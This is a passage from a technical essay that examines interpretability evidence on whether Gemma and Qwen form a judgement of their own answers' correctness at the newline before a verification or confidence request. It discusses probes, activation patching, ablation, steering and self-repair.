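So the question and answer alone determine the margin. Suppose the newline state encodes both completely but contains no evaluation. A decoder could still predict the margin perfectly by recovering q and a from that state and applying G, but the decoder would then be carrying out the evaluation itself. The printed question and answer also determine the margin in this sense, even though they don't contain Gemma's verdict.

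The correlation depends on the instruction being the same in every trial. Suppose the model were asked whether the answer was incorrect in a random half of the trials, and it complied perfectly by reversing the sign of its margin. The newline states would not change, but the correlation between their score and the margin would fall to about zero, even if every state held a finished judgement. So neither a high correlation nor a low one proves whether a verdict was stored. The result is interesting because the decoder was linear, whereas the argument about G relies on a decoder powerful enough to evaluate answers.

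### Two toy cases

Both of the following cases are illustrations, not descriptions of Gemma. They show what a linear probe can and cannot do by itself.

(a) Suppose the newline state consists of two numbers, a question code q and an answer code a. Each is +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the answer is correct when the codes match. The state is enough to judge the answer, because the product qa is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. But a linear probe can only compute w₁q + w₂a + b. The constant b shifts every score equally, so we can ignore it.

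| q | a | Answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | correct | w₁ + w₂ |
| −1 | −1 | correct | −(w₁ + w₂) |
| +1 | −1 | incorrect | w₁ − w₂ |
| −1 | +1 | incorrect | −(w₁ − w₂) |

The scores for the two correct cases lie equally far above and below zero, and so do the scores for the two incorrect cases. Whichever pair lies further out, one of its cases ranks above both cases in the other pair and one ranks below both. Correct cases therefore outrank incorrect ones exactly as often as the reverse, and this also holds when the distances are equal and some scores tie. The AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights, and the correlation between the score and correctness is zero. If an earlier layer had multiplied the two codes and stored the product as a third number, a linear probe could separate correct from incorrect cases perfectly. Success with a linear probe therefore suggests that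 the network has already compared the answer with the question.

Real data are less tidy, because the question or the answer alone may say something about the verdict. Suppose the margin in the toy case were

m = αq + βa + γqa

where only the last term depends on whether the codes match. A linear probe picks up the first two terms, so the best it can do is

r² = (α² + β²) / (α² + β² + γ²)

To reach r = 0.91 without any comparison, the separate effects of question and answer would have to account for 83% of the variance in the margin. That is a large share, but it is possible in trials on the model's own answers. Gemma always picked its most probable next token, so the question fixed the answer, and a question's obscurity might largely predict the verdict. The sharp rise in decodable confidence between the colon and the newline is evidence against question effects as the main source. Features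 of the answer alone, such as how common a name is, could still account for part of that rise.

(b) Now suppose the newline state holds three cues, each +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of the others. The cue c₁ marks whether the answer is the right kind of thing, c₂ whether the topic is familiar, and c₃ whether the answer matches the model's own top candidate. Nothing before the instruction adds them up. The last token of the prompt then computes

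m = c₁ + c₂ + c₃

and the model outputs Yes if the sum is positive. A linear probe that learns to predict the margin gives each cue a weight of 1, so its score equals the margin and r = 1. Even if the probe learns only from the Yes and No labels, it gives the cues equal weights, because they play identical roles, and r is again 1. Yet the network never represented the sum until the last token. The probe did the adding.

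Storing the cues has different consequences from storing their sum, even though a defender of the stored verdict could argue that adding three numbers hardly counts as an evaluation and that the evaluation was essentially done by the newline. If the instruction asked only whether the answer was the right kind of thing, a network with separate cues could answer from c₁ alone, but a network that had stored only a sum of +1 could not, because that sum is compatible with either value of c₁.

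This case also shows that the unexplained variance does not measure how much work the network does after the instruction. Here the network does all the combining late, yet the probe explains all the variance.

The high correlation is therefore strong evidence against the plain form of fresh computation, in which the states before the instruction represent the question and the answer but not how well they fit. It is consistent with both the stored verdict and partial preparation, and does not favor either. It is also consistent with the network evaluating the answer twice, once by the time it reaches the newline and again after the instruction, with only the later evaluation affecting the output. If both evaluations drew on the same knowledge, they would agree closely. Kumaran and colleagues' phrase "not computed de novo" is therefore stronger than the correlation justifies.

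### Information beyond the verdict

The newline score contains a little information about stated confidence that the margin lacks. In Gemma's trivia trials, the margin and stated confidence correlate at 0.604. If the score were related to confidence only through the margin, its correlation with confidence should be about 0.91 × 0.604 = 0.55, but it is 0.60. The partial correlation between the score and confidence, controlling for the margin, is about 0.15.

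Better evidence comes from what Gemma did after its verdict. Kumaran and colleagues then showed it the question, its first answer and its verdict, and asked what it believed the correct answer was. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma changed 528 of the 540 wrong answers it had flagged, but also 26.8% of the wrong answers it had accepted. A newline probe predicted which of these accepted errors Gemma would change (AUROC 0.867, compared with 0.556 for the behavioural measures). So the activations at the newline differ between errors that received the same verdict.

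When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new answer was correct in about a third of the 856 cases, whether or not Gemma had flagged the error. The researchers trained a separate newline probe to predict which changed answers would be correct. Because this probe is a different readout from the verdict score, its results concern what the newline contains, not what the verdict score tracks. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether a changed answer is correct. The baseline combines the available behavioural measures.

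| Setting | Changed answers | Stated confidence | Verdict margin | Behavioural baseline | Newline probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, own trivia errors | 856 | 0.524 | 0.531 | 0.475 | 0.614 |
| Qwen, own trivia errors | 741 | 0.528 | 0.506 | 0.575 | 0.679 |
| Gemma, errors on neutral MNLI items | 663 | 0.527 | 0.552 | 0.512 | 0.862 |
| Gemma, hard foils | 1,444 | 0.510 | 0.656 | 0.637 | 0.859 |
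| Gemma, easy foils | 1,791 | 0.514 | 0.697 | 0.694 | 0.822 |
| Gemma, unrelated foils | 1,915 | 0.519 | 0.711 | 0.706 | 0.813 |

Stated confidence has almost no predictive value in any row, while the newline probe always does better than chance. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the newline state encodes whether the model has the knowledge to fix its error. The evidence for this is weak for Gemma's own trivia errors. With 856 trials, about a third of them successes, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.02, so the probe's 0.614 is clearly above chance, and the baseline's 0.475 probably differs from 0.5 only by chance. But word frequencies and text lengths alone predicted the correctness of second answers with an AUROC of 0.585. Kumaran and colleagues don't specify which trials that figure covers, but if they are the same ones, the activations add only about 0.03.

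The foil results are much stronger, but they have a simpler explanation. Gemma rejected nearly all the unrelated foils, and its replacement answer was then in effect a first attempt at the question. Its success depended mostly on whether it knew the answer, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues could predict from activations at the end of the question, before any answer appeared. The researchers attribute the higher AUROC on foils to the larger and more varied pool of changed answers, but it could equally come from Gemma's knowledge of the topic, which has little to do with judging the foil.

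They did check whether the signal goes beyond topic knowledge, using the same regression with P(IK) that they used for answer changes. Adding the newline score raised the AUROC for a correct second answer from 0.915 to 0.934. A baseline that high suggests the regression covered all trials, including the many in which Gemma kept a correct answer. If so, the result is weak evidence about the changed errors, where the behavioural measures are at chance.

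The signal also doesn't transfer between tasks. The probe that predicts successful changes on trivia has an AUROC of 0.547 on MNLI, and the MNLI probe has an AUROC of 0.477 on trivia. The researchers suggest that these probes use task-specific knowledge. That fits better with the model having information about particular questions than with it having a general estimate of whether it can correct an error.

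### First-order and second-order confidence

Kumaran and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from decision neuroscience that Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw developed in a 2017 paper. In a first-order model of confidence, a single internal variable determines both the choice and the confidence in it. Someone judging whether dots drift left or right, for example, would accumulate evidence for each direction, choose the direction with more evidence, and base their confidence on the size of the difference. In a second-order model, confidence comes from a separate variable, which draws partly on other information and can indicate that the choice already made was wrong.

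The first-order variable in a language model would be the log-probability of the answer tokens. Gemma and Qwen always chose the most probable next token, so the researchers argue that under a first-order model they would have no basis for detecting an error, because their confidence would always be highest for the answer they chose. A second-order evaluation could take place after the answer was complete and favour a different answer. The researchers compare this to the difference between recall and recognition in human memory, where a person may fail to recall a name but still recognize that a suggested one is wrong.

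The argument works for a choice between two options, where the more probable one must have a probability of at least one half, but not for open-ended questions. Suppose a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.4 as the capital of Australia and Canberra 0.35. Sydney is the most probable answer but, by the model's own estimate, more likely wrong than right. A first-order system could reject it by outputting No whenever the probability fell below one half. First-order confidence can therefore be used to detect errors on trivia questions, so evidence for a second-order signal has to come from the measurements.

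Among Gemma's wrong answers, the log-probability has almost no relation to the newline score, and it predicts the verdict with an AUROC of only 0.530, compared with 0.703 for stated confidence. This is some evidence that the verdicts on errors are not simply a cut-off on that log-probability. In Qwen, log-probability predicts the verdict better than stated confidence does across all trials (0.750 compared with 0.703), but worse on errors alone (0.534 compared with 0.655). Some of the verdicts' apparent independence from log-probability may come from the measure, because the mean log-probability is an imperfect guide to how probable the model finds an answer when the probability may be spread over several wordings.

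A first-order signal can also carry more information about correctness than this contrast suggests. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) studied the difference between the scores a model gives to two possible answers, which is the same kind of quantity as the verdict margin. In one task, models judged which of two image patches had the higher contrast. Models were more likely to be right when the score difference was larger, even among images of equal difficulty. As the images became easier, the score difference generally grew on correct trials and generally shrank on errors. We would expect this pattern if a noisy measure of the evidence drives the choice, because when noise causes a mistake on an easy image, it usually favors the wrong answer by only a small margin.

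The researchers then told Qwen to withhold a contrast judgement unless it believed it had at least a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 99.95%, compared with 92.2% when it had to answer every time. The score difference predicted which answers it withheld (AUROC 0.840) better than the physical difficulty of the image did (0.796). So in this task, the signal behind the choice also predicted a later decision about whether to stand by it. Kumaran and colleagues do not think this rules out a second evaluation, and suggest that stated confidence may come from a later stage. They tested perceptual choices, comparisons of city populations and visual reasoning, but not Yes/No verification of an answer.

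### Commitment and correctness

In the error-detection study, the second-order signal is an evaluation of how well an answer fits its question. Kumaran proposed a different reading in June 2026, which is that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer. In the experiments where models either gave their answer to a fictitious user or abstained, they had first stated their confidence in it, with no mention of abstaining. Kumaran measured how well each kind of confidence predicted abstention and correctness on the same trials, and took the difference:

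gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

Four models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning. When the models stated their confidence by choosing a phrase, the gap was positive in all eight combinations of model and question set, ranging from 0.05 to 0.26 with a median of 0.13. The median gap was only 0.018 for the probability of the chosen option, which Kumaran rescaled to match observed accuracy. For four reasoning models on four benchmarks, the gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16.

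The newline score correlates more strongly with the margin (0.91) than with correctness (0.46), but such a gap alone does not show that confidence reflects anything besides correctness. If a model abstains whenever some graded signal falls below a cut-off, that signal will predict abstention better than it predicts correctness, even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Similarly, the newline score's two correlations could arise from a state that only estimates, imperfectly, whether the answer is right.

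Kumaran tried to separate these possibilities by removing from stated confidence everything a linear regression could predict from the option probability. The remainder predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64 across the eight combinations, but not correctness, where the median was 0.49, about chance. When Kumaran instead removed from the option probability everything stated confidence could predict, the remainder predicted both correctness (median 0.69) and abstention (median 0.63).

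Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, its remainder would be noise and would predict neither outcome. That follows only if the noise affects the report but not the decision. If the same noise lowers both the stated confidence and the willingness to commit, the remainder will predict abstention even if stated confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness. The two explanations are then mathematically identical, because in both, confidence is evidence of correctness plus something unrelated to correctness. The experiment shows that the confidence report and the later decision share such a component. Whether to call this component commitment or a systematic error in the model's estimate of correctness is largely a matter of interpretation.

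The activations show a similar split. In Gemma 4, a probe on the state just after the answer predicts later abstention with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer options, the AUROC for abstention is 0.68. Projecting the trials onto the abstention probe's weights gives two well-separated clusters. The smaller contains 15.7% of trials, close to the 15.3% on which the model abstained. Kumaran takes this as a sign that the state is already close to a yes-or-no choice. Gemma 3 shows the same broad pattern. The clusters are weaker evidence than they look, however, because the projections, unlike the AUROCs, do not appear to come from held-out trials. With 5,376 weights in Gemma 3 and only 2,000 trials, fitting alone could produce such clusters.

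Probes at the newline predict Gemma's verdicts on foils presented as "The candidate's answer" about as well as its verdicts on its own answers. This favours reading the signal as an evaluation of fit, because a readiness to commit to one's own answer should not apply to an answer that the prompt attributes to someone else. Part of the signal may still be specific to the model's own answers, since a probe trained on them predicts verdicts on easy foils less well than one trained on the foils.

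## Whether the model uses the early signal

A probe can find information that the network never uses. The newline score predicts Gemma's verdict very well, but the model produces that verdict at the last token of the prompt, where it might use other information that correlates with the score. Testing this requires changing the activations and checking whether the verdict changes too. Kumaran and colleagues did this in the error-detection study, using activation patching and mean ablation.

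### Patching and ablation

Patching starts by damaging the prompt. In each test trial, the researchers replaced the embeddings of the answer tokens, which are the vectors that enter the first layer, with averages over 100 other trials. If x(j, c) is the embedding at answer position j in calibration trial c, the replacement is

x̄(j) = (1/100) Σ_c x(j, c)

The question and the instruction remain intact, but the prompt no longer contains any particular answer. The researchers then ran the network on the damaged prompt and put back a single vector from an undamaged run, at one position p and after one layer ℓ:

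h(p, ℓ) ← h_clean(p, ℓ)

All other positions keep their damaged vectors, and the later layers compute from the mixture. If the model can again tell right answers from wrong ones, the restored vector was sufficient for that in the damaged run. The measure is the share of the lost sensitivity that comes back:

recovery = (d'_patched − d'_corrupted) / (d'_clean − d'_corrupted)

Mean ablation works in the opposite direction. The prompt is intact, and the researchers replace one vector with its average over 200 calibration trials:

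h(p, ℓ) ← h̄(p, ℓ)

Those trials included 50 each of accepted right answers, rejected right answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected wrong answers, so the average does not favor either verdict. Every test trial receives the same vector, so nothing at that position and layer distinguishes one trial from another. If the verdicts get worse, the original vector was necessary.

Restoring a component and erasing it can give conflicting evidence about whether the model uses it, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If a verdict requires both components A and B, restoring A alone doesn't recover the verdict, because B is still damaged, but erasing A alone destroys it. If either component is enough, restoring A alone recovers the verdict, but erasing A alone doesn't change it, because B is still intact.

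### Restoring one position

On 1,000 TriviaQA trials, damaging the answer reduced Gemma's d' from 1.17 to 0.09. The average verdict margin fell from 14.2 to −4.15, so Gemma tends to reject the averaged answer. Restoring the newline at layer 30 brought d' back up to 0.89, which gives

(0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09) = 0.80 / 1.08 = 74%

The table shows the best layer for each position in both models, with recoveries calculated from the published d' values.

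| Restored position | Gemma: layer | d' | Recovery | Qwen: layer | d' | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (damaged prompt) | – | 0.09 | 0% | – | 0.83 | 0% |
| Last answer token | 15 | 1.23 | 106% | 10 | 1.19 | 59% |
| Post-answer newline | 30 | 0.89 | 74% | 15 | 1.25 | 69% |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 | 107% | 19 | 1.45 | 102% |
| Undamaged prompt | – | 1.17 | 100% | – | 1.44 | 100% |

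The result for the last token of the prompt is mainly a check on the method. The verdict depends only on that token's final vector, so restoring the token's vector at a late enough layer must bring back the clean verdict. Recoveries above 100% are probably noise. With 1,000 trials, the standard error of d' is roughly 0.1, or about ten percentage points of recovery in Gemma. Choosing the best layer for each position also slightly inflates the recoveries. Kumaran and colleagues round Gemma's 106% for the last answer token to about 100%.

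Gemma's clean d' of 1.17 is also several standard errors below the 1.67 for the full set of questions, so the 1,000 trials are probably not a random sample of that set.

The damage was much weaker in Qwen, where more than half of the original d' survived even though the prompt no longer contained an answer to judge. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the question tokens, which remained intact, carried information about the question's difficulty. This makes sense because Qwen was checking its own answers, which are more often wrong on hard questions, so rejecting answers to hard questions more often is enough to produce a d' above zero. Qwen's recoveries therefore concern only the 0.61 of d' that was lost, and the newline's apparent advantage over the last answer token comes from a difference of just 0.06.

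The stored verdict account predicts that restoring the newline brings back the original verdicts, including the mistakes. The published measures do not show whether this happens. Different verdicts can produce the same d', and the average margin could recover because the model returns to its usual bias towards Yes. Correlating the clean and patched margins trial by trial would test the prediction directly.

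### Decodable information that restores nothing

The researchers also restored two tokens in the verification instruction, one immediately after the newline and one nine tokens after it. Although probes can predict the verdict from the instruction tokens, restoring either of these two did not raise Gemma's d' at any layer, and erasing them changed d' by less than 0.03. In Qwen, restoring the token after the newline also had no effect.

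A signal can easily be present at a token without affecting the output from there. Every token after the answer can attend to the answer and the newline, so information about the verdict may spread to many positions, while the last token of the prompt draws on only a few of them. Kumaran and colleagues found something similar in their earlier paper on verbal confidence. Gemma's state at the colon before the answer weakly predicted its stated confidence, but intervening there did not change that confidence.

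Information can also be short-lived within a single position. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of models. In five of them, including Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two contributions. In Llama 3.1 8B, this happens especially often at newlines, about 12.4 times per token compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". A probe at one layer may therefore detect something that the next layer partly removes. The verdict signal at Gemma's newline is unlikely to be this short-lived, though, because probes detect it throughout the middle and upper layers.

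The model can use the newline's contents to recover a verdict, unlike those of the tested instruction tokens, but the newline does not necessarily contain an evaluation.

### The answer or its evaluation

Erasing the last answer token removes the answer along with any judgement of it, so Kumaran and colleagues concentrated on the newline. Restoring the token at layer 15 is just as ambiguous, because it returns the answer to Gemma with 47 layers left in which to evaluate it. All three accounts of the verdict predict the results of both erasing and restoring the token, so these interventions cannot distinguish between them.

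The newline is cleaner, but it does not remove the problem. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a restored vector comes from a run in which all the earlier layers processed the clean input. By layer 30, the newline's vector could therefore contain information from the answer, including which answer it was. If the vector contains "Sydney" as well as "probably wrong", restoring it gives the instruction tokens access to both, and the model could evaluate Sydney afresh at those tokens without using the earlier judgement.

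The failure at the instruction tokens makes this possibility harder to dismiss. The verdict can be decoded at the token after the newline, but restoring that token has no effect. Later positions may attend to the newline for the evaluation and not to the token after it. Or the newline may contain something that token lacks, and the identity of the answer is an obvious candidate.

The gap between layers gives some reason to think the newline carries an evaluation of the answer rather than just the answer. Restoring the newline works best at layer 30, and restoring the last token of the prompt works best at layer 35. If the same timing holds in the patched run, the network has few layers in which to extract the answer, recall the relevant fact and compare the two. But the question tokens are intact in the damaged run, so the network may already have produced its own candidate answer by layer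 30. It would then only need to compare that candidate with the extracted answer, which might take very few layers.

A better experiment would keep the answer and change the question. "Canberra" is right for the capital of Australia and wrong for the capital of New Zealand. Researchers could take the newline state from the Australian prompt and insert it into the New Zealand one. If the verdict changed from No to Yes, the identity of the answer could not be the cause, because both prompts contain the same answer. The inserted state might still contain information about the question, but the experiment would remove one of the two confounds. Kumaran and colleagues did not run this experiment. They swapped and steered states in their experiments on stated confidence, but for the Yes/No verdict they only restored a trial's own state or replaced it with an average.

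*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, recommends patching unrelated states as a control and warns that a clean state may not fit a damaged context. Inserting the newline from an unrelated trial would show how much of the recovery comes from giving the network any normal-looking vector at that position. Such a vector is more likely to affect the average margin than d', because it could restore the bias towards Yes but could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. Some of the missing 26% could come from a poor fit with the damaged vectors still present at other positions, so the newline might hold more of the signal than patching it recovers.

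### Erasing one position or two

In Gemma, erasing the newline alone has no detectable effect at any layer. The largest change in d' is 0.062, at layer 27, from a clean value of 1.20, and the margin changes by at most 0.90. Erasing the last answer token destroys the model's sensitivity up to about layer 22, and the effect fades in later layers. Between layers 25 and 29, erasing both positions does more damage than erasing the last answer token alone.

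| Layer in Gemma | d' without the last answer token | d' without that token and the newline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.14 | – |
| 10 | −0.18 | – |
| 22 | −0.21 | – |
| 25 | 0.44 | – |
| 27 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 28 | 1.05 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 1.26 | extra deficit gone |

The negative values are small enough to be mostly noise around a sensitivity of zero. At layer 27, erasing the last answer token alone lowers d' by 0.38, and erasing the newline alone lowers it by at most 0.062. Erasing both lowers it by 0.89, about twice the sum of the separate drops. Qwen behaves similarly. Erasing its newline alone changes d' by at most 0.14, but at layer 15, when the last answer token is already erased, also erasing the newline lowers d' from 0.93 to 0.45.

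The joint ablation is the most direct evidence that the model uses the newline state. With the prompt intact and the last answer token erased at layer 27, d' is 0.51 higher when the newline keeps its normal vector for that layer than when the newline is erased too. The model must therefore use the newline state, at least when the last answer token is erased.

The ablations also shift the average margin, which d' does not measure. Erasing the last answer token at layer 28 lowers Gemma's average margin by 11.8, from about 14 to about 2, yet d' is still 1.05. The ablation at that depth removes most of the model's inclination towards Yes but little of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Erasing both that token and the newline lowers the margin by 17.0, so the average verdict becomes No, and d' drops to 0.58.

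### Why erasing the newline alone does nothing

Kumaran and colleagues attribute the lack of effect from erasing the newline to redundancy between it and the last answer token. If either token can supply the evaluation, restoring the newline should still work.

Timing cannot explain why ablating the newline has no effect at any layer. A late ablation may miss a signal that the model has already used, since replacing a vector at layer 40 cannot undo what other positions read from it at layer 28. But if the verdict depended only on information passing through the newline, erasing the newline at the last layer before any other position had read it would block all of that information. The information must therefore have another route, or the newline must be able to recover it.

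Recovery is possible because the ablation affects only one layer. If the researchers erase the newline at layer 20, it can attend to the answer again at layer 21 and rebuild the missing information. If they also erase the last answer token, the newline loses its main source for rebuilding that information. The published ablations cannot distinguish rebuilding from two copies held side by side, because both predict this pattern. Replacing the newline vector at every layer from 20 onwards, while leaving the answer intact, would distinguish them. d' should fall if the newline normally supplies the evaluation and only rebuilds it after damage, but not if the last answer token holds a second usable copy.

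The rest of the network may also compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each remaining layer contributed to the score of the token the model had originally predicted. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the score lowered it less. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating a component as unimportant just because ablating it has little effect.

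Compensation on that scale could not hide a large role for the newline. If Gemma compensated for 70% of the damage, the observed changes would be the remaining 30%, so the full effects would be at most about 0.21 in d' and 3.0 in the margin, each around a fifth of the clean value. But the 70% comes from a different model and a different kind of ablation, and it may not apply to individual trials. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, erased single attention heads on ordinary text and found that compensation varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original loss.

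Rushing and Nanda defined self-repair after a head is removed as the difference between the change in the correct token's score and the change in the head's direct contribution to that score. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Some of this is a side effect of normalization, in which the network divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head often shrinks the vector, so the division makes the remaining contributions larger than before. By a rough estimate, this rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct contribution. It does not require any component to respond to the damage or take over the head's function.

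A more recent study suggests that much of the apparent repair is present before the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied True/False verdicts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect that separates true from false statements. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons by a controlled amount λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps them. They then measured how much each later component supported the correct verdict, and found that the support followed a straight line:

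E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal, and γ is the component's fixed response to it. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 components partly oppose the signal in the normal run, and they oppose it less when it shrinks. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the responses at ½ and −½ fairly well, which supports a fixed response over a backup that switches on after damage. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation tested, far less than Rushing and Nanda's results would suggest.

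If counterweights also act on the signal from Gemma's newline, erasing the newline removes both the signal and the opposition to it. The ablation then measures the net effect, which can be small even if later layers use the newline. Ahmad and colleagues also observed something close to the joint ablation result. In models with two core neurons, weakening both at low doses moved the later components more than the sum of the separate effects, because when only one neuron is weakened, the other still supplies the signal. Two sources can therefore supply the same verdict, and testing one alone can understate its importance. The experiment does not show when a verdict forms, since the request for a True/False judgement comes before the statement in the prompt.

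Compensation probably plays some part in Gemma too, but a second copy of the signal, or a rebuilt one, would explain the joint ablation result more directly. In either case, the newline could be useful to the model without being necessary.

### The gap around layer 30

The patching and ablation profiles are not fully consistent. Restoring the newline works best at layer 30, so later layers must be able to read it. But by layer 30, erasing both the newline and the last answer token no longer causes an additional deficit, and erasing only the last answer token leaves d' at 1.26. An intact run apparently no longer depends on either position by that layer.

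These findings are compatible if the transfer of information continues for longer than necessary. Ablating the two positions together reduces Gemma's d' from 1.20 to 0.31 at layer 27 and to 0.58 at layer 28. This suggests that roughly a quarter of the usable sensitivity has reached other positions by layer 27, half by layer 28 and nearly all by layer 30. In the damaged run, those other positions have received nothing useful, so restoring the newline at layer 31 or later can still help, even though the intact run barely depends on the two positions by then.

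The exact layers are also uncertain. All of Gemma's best patching layers are multiples of five. If the researchers patched only every fifth layer, the true peak for the newline could be a few layers earlier or later, which could narrow the apparent mismatch.

By layer 30, the model can give its verdict without the newline and the last answer token, but it is unclear where else the signal is held. The last token of the prompt restores the verdict best at layer 35, and erasing it reduces d' to zero from layer 40 to layer 60. The last token may already hold most of the signal at layer 30, with the newline as a backup. But some of the signal could be spread over the instruction tokens between the newline and the end of the prompt.

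The tests on two instruction tokens do not rule out that the instruction tokens together carry the whole computation. If twenty tokens each received a copy of the signal and the model needed any ten of them to produce a good verdict, restoring one token would have no effect because nine more would be missing. Erasing one would also have no effect because nineteen would remain. These are the two null results that the researchers report. If the tokens instead made equal, independent contributions, erasing one of twenty would lower d' by about 0.06. The observed changes of less than 0.03 are weak evidence against that version, but only for the two tokens tested.

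Erasing the whole group at once would test this. The instruction is the same in every trial, so replacing the vectors at its tokens with their averages would preserve most of what they encode about the instruction and remove what they encode about the particular question and answer. If researchers did this for every instruction token except the last, from the first layer onwards, the last token would have to get its information directly from the question, the answer and the newline. A d' near 1.20 would mean the model can reach its verdict without any evaluation at the intermediate tokens, while a large drop would mean those tokens relay or compute something the verdict depends on.

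## How a self-assessment reaches the output: the confidence experiments

The experiments on Yes/No verdicts show that Gemma can use the state at the newline, but they do not trace the route from there to the end of the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues had already traced such a route for verbal confidence in a paper released in March 2026, a month before the error-detection study, and later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They tested whether the model reads out a confidence it has already stored (cached retrieval) or computes one after the request (just-in-time computation).

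### The rating prompt

The main prompt begins by introducing a question and "an answer you previously provided". The question and Gemma's answer follow, then a newline, then a request to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ends with "Confidence" and a colon, more than a hundred tokens after the newline. Gemma outputs the first token of its rating at this colon. Each rating begins with a different token, so the first token identifies the rating.

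As in the verification prompt, the newline state cannot depend on the request, but the opening line already suggests that the text will return to the answer. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that confidence forms before the model is aware it will have to give a rating. That holds for the specific request, but their experiments don't show whether the confidence signal would form without the earlier hint.

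The surrounding text affects Gemma's ratings. When Gemma first produced the answers, the rating instructions came at the start of the prompt. Its ratings of the same answers in that prompt and the later one have a correlation of only 0.63, so they share about 40% of their variance. Chance can't explain the difference, because Gemma always chose the most probable token. If Gemma stores its confidence at the newline, either the stored value or its conversion into a rating must depend on more than the question and the answer.

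### Steering the rating

The researchers first tried to change the ratings by adding a vector to the residual stream, a method called activation steering. They averaged the activations of 25 trials that Gemma rated "Almost certain" and of 25 that it rated "No chance", and took the difference:

v = μ(high) − μ(low)

All 50 answers were correct, so v does not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They scaled v to 3% of the length of the residual vector and added it to the activation h at one position and layer, with a strength α of 2 or 5:

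h ← h + αv

Subtracting the vector instead should lower the rating. The test used 200 questions with an average rating of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering at the newline moved the ratings in the expected direction, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering also worked at the last answer token, but not at the first answer token, the token after the newline or an earlier colon inside the instruction. The effect peaked at earlier layers for the newline than for the final colon, as we would expect if information moves from the newline to the final colon.

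Kumaran and colleagues argue that steering at the newline should do nothing if the model computes its confidence just in time, but partial preparation also predicts an effect. The vector v contains everything that differs on average between the two groups of trials, such as how familiar the topics are. If later tokens combine these cues into a rating, changing the cues at the newline will change the rating.

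Steering can also disrupt a network by producing unusual activations. The researchers report that their interventions stay within the natural variation between trials, but their figures don't support this for the stronger steering. At the newline in layer 25, 90% of the cosine similarities between trials lie between 0.998 and 1.000. The steered activation has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the original at a strength of 2, but only 0.992 to 0.994 at a strength of 5. General disruption is still an unlikely explanation, because steering changes the next token's activations by about the same amount without affecting the ratings.

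### Swapping states between trials

The newline might only pass on which answer the model gave, leaving later tokens to evaluate it. To test this for stated confidence, the researchers took the newline state from one trial, the donor, and used it to replace the newline state in another, the recipient. The recipient's question and answer stayed in the prompt. Donors and recipients had either high or low confidence ratings, which gave four combinations, each with 400 recipients. Only 221 low-confidence trials were available, so some were used more than once. The researchers also matched donors to recipients by question and answer length.

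Swapping states between trials with similar confidence measures how much a state from another trial disrupts the rating by itself. Beyond that baseline, states from low-confidence trials lowered the ratings in high-confidence trials, and states from high-confidence trials raised the ratings in low-confidence trials. The effect was strongest at layer 26. Swaps at the token after the newline had no such effect.

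The increase is the more informative result. If the newline state contained only the identity of the donor's answer, inserting it would create a mismatch with the recipient's question, which should lower confidence or disrupt the rating. There would be no particular reason for a high-confidence donor to raise it. The newline state must therefore contain something related to confidence.

A donor state could change the rating without carrying a finished judgement. It can carry cues about the donor's question, such as whether the topic is familiar, and later tokens may combine these with other information. It could even contain enough of the donor's question and answer for later layers to evaluate the pair. A stricter test would use donors and recipients with the same question but different answers, such as Canberra and Sydney for the capital of Australia. Cues about the question alone would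 then be identical, so they could not explain a change in the rating.

Kumaran and colleagues found effects at the newline but not at the next token when they used a 0–100 scale, when they tested Qwen 2.5 7B, and when they used math problems and multiple-choice questions. Gemma gave mostly high ratings on the multiple-choice questions, and there the swaps mainly raised low ratings.

### The token that launches the answer

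Gemma produces the probabilities for the first answer token at the colon just before the answer. If its stated confidence were read from the process that generated the answer, changing the activations at this colon might change the confidence rating. Steering them, restoring them after damage and replacing them with an average all had no effect on the rating. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that Gemma evaluates the answer separately from generating it.

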